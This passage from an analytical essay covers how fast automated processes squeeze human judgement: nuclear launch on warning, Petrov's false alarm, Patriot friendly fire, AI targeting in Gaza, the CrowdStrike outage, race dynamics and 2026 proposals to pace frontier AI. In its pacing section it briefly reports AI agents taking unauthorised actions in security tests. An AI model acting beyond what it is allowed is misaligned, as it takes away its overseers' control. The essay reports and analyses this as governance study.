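| 19 October | Argues strongly for a blockade and against a surprise attack |
| 20 October | Wants a blockade, then an air strike if work on the missile sites continues |
| 21 October | Wants a blockade, with the next step left open |
| 25 October | Suggests bombing the missile base instead of tightening the blockade |

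Stern is harsher in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, describing Robert Kennedy as confrontational from the first day to the last. White gives him more credit for changing his mind, but neither historian accepts the memoir's portrait of him. Their criticism weakens the 24-hour judgement less than most of the book, because Kennedy's early support for an invasion, which he left out, makes that judgement more believable. White also finds that the president at first thought an air strike was necessary.

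According to the memoir, the president first told congressional leaders about the missiles shortly before he announced the blockade, and many of them demanded an attack. He later remarked that they had reacted much as his advisers had six days earlier. However, besides having less time, the leaders had missed the arguments and military briefings.

More time did not make everyone steadily more cautious. On 23 October, ExComm agreed that if Soviet or Cuban forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, bombers would destroy an anti-aircraft missile site once the president gave specific permission. McNamara said they could do this within two hours of the news. Four days later, a missile brought down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Almost everyone wanted to attack the next morning, but the president refused and asked for proof that the plane had not crashed by accident. The next day, the Soviet Union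 agreed to remove its missiles. If the reprisal had been automatic, American bombs would have fallen on Soviet crews before then. Stern adds that the president overruled nearly all his advisers when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The outcome therefore depended on who made the final decision as well as on how long the group talked.

The crisis also remained dangerous for as long as it lasted. Michael Dobbs (2008) argues in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the greatest risk came from events that neither leader controlled. On 27 October, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union for 90 minutes, and according to Dobbs's reconstruction, American commanders took an hour and a half to tell McNamara. Overloaded circuits delayed emergency messages by four hours.

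The most important fact also did not come out in the discussions. Soviet forces in Cuba had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, which they could have used against an invasion, and the president never knew this during the crisis. Given how much he didn't know, the blockade was a good choice partly because it let him attack later, while an attack would have ruled out going back to a blockade.

### Launch on warning

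A president deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles might have only a few minutes. Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Its purpose is to use land-based missiles before they can be destroyed in their silos, whose locations are known. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, quotes a 1968 history in which the US Strategic Air Command described launch on warning as the best military answer to Soviet missiles launched from submarines. The option became part of American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

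The sequence starts when satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, about one minute after launch according to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. Crews at warning centres must then judge whether the signal is real. Senior commanders brief the president, who chooses from a book of prepared war plans or, if time permits, asks for an alternative. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the president does not need agreement from military advisers or Congress to order a launch. Nobody can call the launched missiles back if the warning turns out to be false.

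| What the estimate covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile from Russia to the United States | About 30 minutes | NTI |
| Warning, briefing and decision together | At most 18 to 28 minutes | NTI |
| The president's decision | At most 10 minutes | Bruce Blair |
| The president's decision | At best 2 to 3 minutes | NTI |

NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, gets the second figure by subtracting the time needed to launch, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for those on submarines. A separate NTI timeline shows that assessing the attack uses up most of the remaining time. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, gave a longer estimate of 10 minutes in The Japan Times (2017), which is still less than a hundredth of the day that Robert Kennedy thought too short.

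Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so the United States could still retaliate hours later even if its missile silos were destroyed. Critics of launch on warning therefore see little reason to risk acting on a false alarm. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Christopher Ford, 2010) describes the long dispute over taking missiles off alert. A common objection is that two countries that had done this might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, which would look like preparation for an attack. In 2018 Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time. The resulting study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, assesses the options and the danger of a launch on false warning.

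### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

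Petrov later explained that a surprise attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had confirmed nothing. He also said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even, but his reasons supported more confidence that it was false. If a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000, any given alarm is 100 times as likely to be false as true. The ratio becomes about 10,000 to 1 if only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few. These numbers are invented, and the chance of attack was probably higher than usual that month, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September.

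A computer could make the same calculation if somebody had thought to program it, but Petrov could use what he knew about nuclear strategy even though nobody had built that knowledge into the warning system. His case is good evidence that a person can catch an error the designers did not foresee.

But we cannot tell from one correct judgement how often people would judge correctly. If the United States really had begun with five missiles, the same reasoning would have led Petrov to the wrong conclusion. He thought a colleague with more conventional military training might have passed the alarm on. Even then, senior officers would have had to decide what to do, and radar could have shown within minutes that no missiles were coming. The claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war therefore goes beyond the evidence.

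On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake under similar pressure. They shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them.

A second source of information may be more dependable than one officer's instinct. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

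Automation can also reduce the pressure to decide quickly. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman describes a Soviet system called Perimeter. If leaders activated it in a crisis and nuclear explosions then cut off communications, a small crew in a bunker could order retaliation. Its designers argued that leaders who knew retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was real. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Perimeter never misidentifying another disaster as a nuclear attack.

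### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Air defence crews can have even less time than a president. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile type and six to seven for another, and the defenders had to fire well before impact. The Army psychologist John Hawley explains in a report for the think tank CNAS (2017) that operators of the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system can fire by itself.

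During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

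The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two out of 11. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, the two friendly-fire engagements would amount to one error per million, a rate that very few weapons tests could detect.

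The board found three main problems. The electronic system for identifying aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in exercises. Batteries shared little information with other units, so a crew could be "very much alone". And Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and operators had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

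Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. A British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its path was changing. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

Before the second shooting, the crew had left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby as a precaution, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons. When an officer responded to an apparent missile by ordering the launchers made ready, the system fired at once.

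The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Displays and training matter at least as much as the power to refuse, because an operator who sees only a false missile track has no good reason to hold fire. Hawley warns that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

### The case for removing the human step

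Suppose two warships can each detect a target and fire in five seconds, but both require an officer's approval, which takes another 20. If one navy drops the requirement, its ship can fire 20 seconds before the other, which may sink before its officer has decided. The second navy then has a strong reason to drop the requirement too. Once it does, neither ship can fire sooner than the other, and no officer reviews the decision to fire on either one.

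Promises of restraint may not prevent this, because a rival could remove the approval step with a software change that outsiders cannot see. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if rivals let machines make faster decisions, even bad ones. An enemy can also make approval impossible by jamming the link between a drone and its pilot. In Ukraine, where both sides jam drones heavily, software that can complete an attack after losing contact is valuable even if it chooses no faster than a person.

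The argument for removing human approval is strongest where a few seconds can determine who survives, as in missile defence. It is weaker when commanders choose which building to bomb, because the strike can usually wait an hour. The benefit of speed also has to exceed the harm from the accidents it causes. If removing approval is worth 10 units a year but adds a 1% yearly chance of an accidental war that does 2,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 20 units a year, and a country does better to keep approval even if its rival does not. If the added chance is 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 2 units and the country does better to remove approval. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so each side can pick an estimate that supports what it already wants to do.

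Scharre calls one kind of accident a "flash war", after the stock market's Flash Crash. One side's autonomous system might misclassify a manoeuvre as an attack and fire. The other side's system would respond according to its own rules, and the fighting could spread before either government understood how it had begun. A stock exchange can pause trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but no institution can pause two opposing armed forces or reverse the deaths.

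There has been no flash war, and the evidence for the danger is mostly theoretical. In a RAND war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues found that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended, but this was one game with human players and imagined technology. A real flash war would also require both sides to let machines strike back. A system that can only intercept incoming missiles is less likely to start a chain of reprisals, although it can still shoot down the wrong aircraft.

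Faster action also leaves less time to correct false reports. On 27 October 1962, McNamara told the president that an anti-aircraft shell had hit a Navy plane over Cuba. Dobbs found that the plane was undamaged. An automatic reprisal would have followed the false report just as it would have followed a true one.

Rivals can sometimes agree to protect each other's time to decide. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after messages were delayed during the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1972 to avoid dangerous manoeuvres between their ships. Restraint may be easier to agree on for how forces behave than for how they decide, because a captain can see whether another ship keeps its distance but not whether its weapons require human approval.

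### Cyber defence

Defenders of computer networks face deadlines that their attackers set. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, tracks the average time between the release of a fix for a software flaw and the first known attack using that flaw. The average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. The 2023 average comes from Mandiant's own set of 138 flaws exploited that year and leaves out 15 extreme cases. Including them raises it to 47 days, so the popular claim that attackers now need only five days depends heavily on excluding those cases.

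Other data do suggest that attackers have become faster. VulnCheck, a firm that keeps a list of exploited flaws, found that attackers had used 23.6% of the flaws it added in 2024, and 32.1% of those it added in the first half of 2025, on or before the day they became public. Both firms study only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and most flaws are never used.

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. A person could review an urgent fix within a few hours, so human judgement accounts for little of the delay. More of it probably comes from finding the affected machines, testing the fix and agreeing when to interrupt work.

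Automatic defence is easier to justify against an intruder who is already moving through a network. Software can disconnect a suspicious computer, and staff can reconnect it if the alarm was false. But rapid defence can also cause damage. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff around the world had to repair many of the machines by hand. Automatic counterattacks would be even riskier, because attackers often work through other people's computers.

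### Seconds to review a target

Armies also use AI to choose targets, and the problem is often the number of targets to review. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender, based on the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the investigation, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined every target independently.

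If the officers' account is right, the short reviews were largely a choice. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. If each took an hour, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish them in about 37 days. A moving target may require a quick decision about when to strike, but analysts can usually examine the evidence that someone is a militant before anyone finds him.

The US Army has also looked for ways to make targeting faster. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports that about 20 people in one Army corps, using the software platform Maven, could match the work of a targeting staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The corps tested this goal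 in exercises, so the figure does not show how long anyone spends on a real strike.

There is little evidence from recent wars. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a report in March 2026 that the Pentagon was still using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to support its bombing campaign in Iran. That does not establish whether Claude helped select targets or how closely people checked its work. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often leaves it unclear how much humans were involved in an attack.

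### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US government have gone to court over who may require human involvement when the military uses AI. During talks on a $200 million contract, the company refused to allow the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted contractors to accept all lawful uses. He designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from certain military contracts, and the company sued in March 2026.

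Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation that month and ruled against it on 27 August, calling it "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The government argued that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation. It also said it had acted because the company refused contract terms, not because of the company's views on safety.

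On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting in a separate case, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the government, explains that the two rulings concern different laws. The law in the California case focuses on adversaries who might sabotage military systems, while the law in the Washington case covers anyone able to disrupt them, so the Pentagon did not have to show bad intentions. Lin's August order remained in effect after the appeals court ruled.

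Neither ruling settles whether an AI model can safely choose targets. Anthropic's objection about reliability could weaken as models improve, but the Pentagon's position that a private company should not constrain military action does not depend on how good the model is.

### Nuclear weapons and the UN talks

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no inspections or penalties, and Russia was not part of it. It also set no limit on how much AI either country may use to detect an attack or recommend a response. A decision would still be consistent with the statement if software produced the warning and a list of responses, and a president had two minutes to choose one.

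Agreement on other weapons has been harder to reach. Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention once someone activates them, and that person may not know exactly what they will strike, or when and where. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Governments disagree about whether to add specific bans and limits.

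The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an international instrument within two years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

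About 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

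The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Under these rules, a Patriot battery could probably still fire automatically at incoming missiles, but negotiators would have to decide how to restrict it when many friendly aircraft are nearby.

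## Can fast processes be slowed down?

Requiring a person to approve each strike slows an automated weapon one decision at a time. Engineers, companies and governments can also slow a whole process without anyone reviewing individual decisions. They have five main ways to do this.

| Measure | Example | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the rate | A bank limits how much cash a card can withdraw per day | Limits the damage before someone notices a problem | Honest heavy users have to wait |
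| Batch decisions | An exchange collects orders and executes them together | Removes most of the reward for being slightly faster | Urgent cases wait with the rest |
| Pause on a trigger | A stock market halts after a steep fall | Interrupts a runaway process and leaves normal business alone | False alarms, missed dangers and a rush to act before the limit |
| Release in stages | A software company updates 1% of computers first | Limits how many people a fault can reach | The last group waits longest, and the first bears most of the risk |
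| Require a waiting period | A gun shop hands over a pistol days after the sale | Gives people time to calm down or learn more | Delays everyone, including people with an urgent need |

How much a rate cap helps depends on how people discover faults. If an auditor is due in a month, halving the rate halves the number of people harmed before she arrives. If an agency investigates only after its thousandth complaint, halving the rate may just double the time until that complaint, without reducing the number of people harmed.

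Batching can also improve the decisions themselves. The UK's kidney-sharing scheme serves patients who have a willing donor but not a compatible one. Four times a year, it looks for swaps between these patient-donor pairs. Ten pairs allow 45 possible two-way swaps and 40 pairs allow 780, so a larger batch gives each patient a better chance of a match, but a patient may wait up to three months for the next search.

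Waiting periods and staged releases apply to every case, so they don't depend on anyone recognising the dangerous ones. A trigger leaves ordinary cases alone, but someone has to decide in advance which signs of danger should activate it.

### What a pause needs

A circuit breaker works only if it measures the right thing. Sandberg argues that the measured quantity must be both necessary and sufficient for a pause. If the quantity can pass its limit when nothing is wrong, the breaker gives false alarms. If a problem can occur while the quantity stays within its limit, the breaker misses it, much as the voltage rise in Spain was too brief to count as a violation. Stock exchanges watch prices and volumes, but Sandberg points out that the first sign of a wider crisis may be a change in how prices move together.

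When danger is rare, even a good trigger produces mostly false alarms, like the Soviet missile warning of 1983. Suppose a system checks for danger every minute, about 526,000 times a year, and wrongly detects it once in 10,000 checks. It will pause needlessly about 53 times a year. If there is one real emergency a year, about 98% of the pauses are false, and staff will be tempted to switch the trigger off. Requiring two independent signals to agree would cut the false alarms to about one every 190 years. But if each signal catches 90% of emergencies, the two together catch only 81%.

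Neither signal helps with an emergency that nobody imagined. A breaker can make such an emergency worse if people trust it enough to keep smaller reserves. One remedy is to reverse the default, so that the process stops unless someone keeps it going. Many trains brake automatically when the driver fails to respond to a regular prompt. This works whether the driver has fallen asleep or had a heart attack, so the designers did not need to list the possible causes. The system does not stop an alert driver from passing a red signal.

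Pausing a process also requires a state in which it can safely stop. Trading in a share can stop for five minutes without harm, but stopping a power grid causes a blackout. An airliner has to keep moving to stay in the air, so at most it can circle near an airport for as long as its fuel lasts. If a ventilator stops during an operation, the patient may suffer brain damage within minutes.

Stopping a process can also lead to a different emergency. When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as their designers intended. But a reactor still produces about 7% of its full heat just after shutdown, and the fuel in all three melted after the tsunami disabled the cooling. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi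 stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to reach a safer position at the side of the road.

Surgeons cannot safely stop halfway through an operation, but they can pause before it starts. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist makes the team stop to confirm specific things before the anaesthetic, before the incision and before the patient leaves the room. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced it. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change across 101 hospitals in Ontario, where hospitals had to report publicly whether they used the list. Perhaps some teams there read it out without checking much. A pause helps only if people can use the time, and careful thought is harder to enforce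 than the pause itself.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 shows the kind of damage that staged release can prevent. The file crashed more than eight million devices in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That is about 100,000 devices a minute.

The file made the software look for a 21st item of input when there were only 20, and the resulting memory error crashed Windows. Computers that came online after CrowdStrike withdrew the file were safe, according to its *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). A crash was a poor state to stop in, because many of the computers that had already crashed kept crashing on restart before they could download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident*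 (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

CrowdStrike had a slower, more careful process for updates to the software itself. The faulty file was Rapid Response Content, a category meant for reacting quickly to new threats. Such content had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company has since given customers more control over where and when they receive it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) also lists upgraded tests, additional deployment stages and acceptance checks.

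CrowdStrike could have sent the file to 1% of the eight million machines, waited an hour, sent it to 10%, waited another hour and then sent it to the rest. About 80,000 machines would have crashed in the first stage, and the company could have stopped there. If the update had been sound, the last group would have received it two hours late.

Staging works best against faults that show up quickly and often. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a company needs about $3/p$ machines in the first stage, where $p$ is the share of machines that fail. If one in 10,000 fails, the company needs 30,000 machines, and somebody still has to notice that the three or so crashes are related. A fault that takes a week to appear would get through a one-hour stage, however many machines it includes. Sandberg notes that the time needed to find a bug is typically proportional to the average time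 between failures. More testers can shorten that time, but they may not help when a failure depends on people or the surroundings, which testers can't speed up.

### The cost of waiting for a fix

Slow updates leave systems exposed. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. About two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in English hospitals that had not installed the fix. A two-hour delay is much shorter, but it can still matter during an attack.

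The harm from the exposure can be compared with the benefit of staging. Suppose one update in 10,000 would crash every machine that received it, and staging would prevent nearly all of those crashes. Staging then prevents about 0.0001 crashes per machine for each update. Suppose also that a successful attack does ten times as much harm as a crash. If attackers reach one unprotected machine in a million each hour, each hour of delay does as much harm as 0.00001 crashes per machine, so staging is worthwhile if it delays the update by less than about ten hours. If an attack is under way and reaches one machine in 10,000 each hour, that limit falls to about six minutes.

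These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a security company should vary the delay with the threat. It also needs some discipline about what counts as urgent, because a fast lane that is useful in an attack becomes dangerous when staff send routine updates through it to save time.

### Why one actor rarely slows down alone

CrowdStrike could slow its own updates without asking anyone. A company finds it harder to slow down when its rivals gain from the delay. Suppose two companies share a market worth 12 units. If they work at the same speed, they get 6 each. If one is faster, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Working fast also risks accidents that damage the whole industry, so each company that works fast costs both of them 3 units on average.

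| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by going fast whether B goes slowly (7 instead of 6) or fast (0 instead of −1). The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 0, although each would have got 6 if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

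A rule that applies to both companies can change their choice by penalizing speed. If the expected penalty for going fast is more than 1 unit, each company does better by going slowly, whatever the other does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine of just over 2 units is enough. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10 units, which is as much as the winner earns from the market.

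Verification can help even without fines. If the companies face the same choice every month and can see what the other did, a company that breaks its promise gains 1 unit in the first month, then loses 6 units every month once its rival responds. This deterrent fails if a month's lead is enough to win the race for good.

The example also shows when a company would slow down on its own. If each fast company harms itself and its rival by more than 4 units each, instead of 3, going slowly is better whatever the rival does. A company's view of its own risks can therefore matter as much as its view of its competitors. But the table includes only harm to the two companies. If an accident would mostly harm other people, both may go fast when society would much prefer them to wait.

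Letting rivals see each other's progress may backfire. Sandberg cites a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. In the model, teams tend to neglect safety, and public information about their progress increases the danger. An inspector might avoid this problem by confirming that a company is following the rules without revealing how advanced its models are.

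### The attempt to pace AI development

In 2026, employees and executives at the leading AI companies began asking for such a rule. On 28 July, 1,134 employees, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) put the number at more than 1,300 by September. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position much as in the example above, with none of them able to risk slowing down alone.

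OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training during the summer after their AI agents took unauthorised actions in security tests. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models again in September and later reported that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to a Chinese business report, Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a broader plan that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He defined pacing as continuing to train models while taking enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. He worried most that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He compared the evaluators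 to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to admitting them whether or not its rivals did.

Amodei also argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weak models available then. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those risks. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he wants to use the time for: better day-to-day operations, alignment (making models behave as intended), research into what happens inside models, and testing. This answers one objection to a pause, that nobody would know what to do with it.

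Other powerful people were less willing to slow AI down. President Donald Trump vowed not to hold the technology back, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example is fair evidence that companies sometimes wait even when their competitors don't, though a company gives up less by delaying one finished product than by slowing the research behind the next several.

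On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord may improve the chance of catching a violation, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so the fine in the example stays at zero.

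The companies may also be unable to make a binding agreement by themselves. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might prevent one, since an agreement among competitors to hold back can look like a cartel. Amodei wants government support for this reason. The government has shown that it can delay models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

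### What changed in November

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for legislation but rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable. One of its five principles is a waiting period. A company that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to develop further frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and a government agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would also let regulators block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposed no values for the thresholds.

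Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, that smaller-scale research continues, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. A training run is safer to stop than an aircraft, because a company can delay the start or save a half-trained model without hurting anyone. But the models already in use keep running, and rivals keep developing theirs. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released new versions of its leading models by 26 November, and Google had released Gemini Neon.

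As a first step towards the legal waiting period, Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research during its first 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models separate a self-improving AI from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. These are upper limits because people and older models would continue the research during each wait.

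Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the six-week pause happened. The company set the original date, decides when its security is good enough, and draws the line between safety research and capability research. But in October, before its shares began trading on 19 November, it told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the commentator believes something was delayed. The disclosure is some evidence of a delay, but it isn't evidence that the extra time made the model safer.

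Embedded evaluators could fill this gap if they have enough access. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has agreed to admit some. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring speed by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Companies would agree not to go below a set score until they can monitor their models properly. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), OpenAI published scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. (Perplexity as textbooks define it cannot fall below 1, so these scores must be on another scale.) Pachocki concedes that the score does not directly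 track the tasks people care about, and better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A model could therefore become dangerous without reaching the limit, so the limit would fail Sandberg's test of necessity. Publishing the scores also lets each company see how far behind it is, which makes the race worse in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. On 30 November, OpenAI separately called for adjustable caps on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each new threshold.

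ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that limits on American AI companies would also slow their Chinese rivals, contrary to the common assumption that those rivals would keep their pace and eventually take the lead. Chinese companies gain much of their speed by following American ones, for example by training on the outputs of American models. The paper estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow. If American companies held back each model for six more months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. These are estimates about rules that nobody has tried, and if American companies stopped for long enough, Chinese companies would eventually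 run out of American advances to follow.

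## Can human judgement be sped up or exercised in advance?

People cannot slow the fall in a power grid's frequency enough to deliberate about it, and companies that agree to slow down may not keep their word. People can instead try to fit their judgement to a fast process by deciding before the event, using AI to deliberate faster, or having machines check other machines and pass only some cases to a person.

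### Deciding before the emergency

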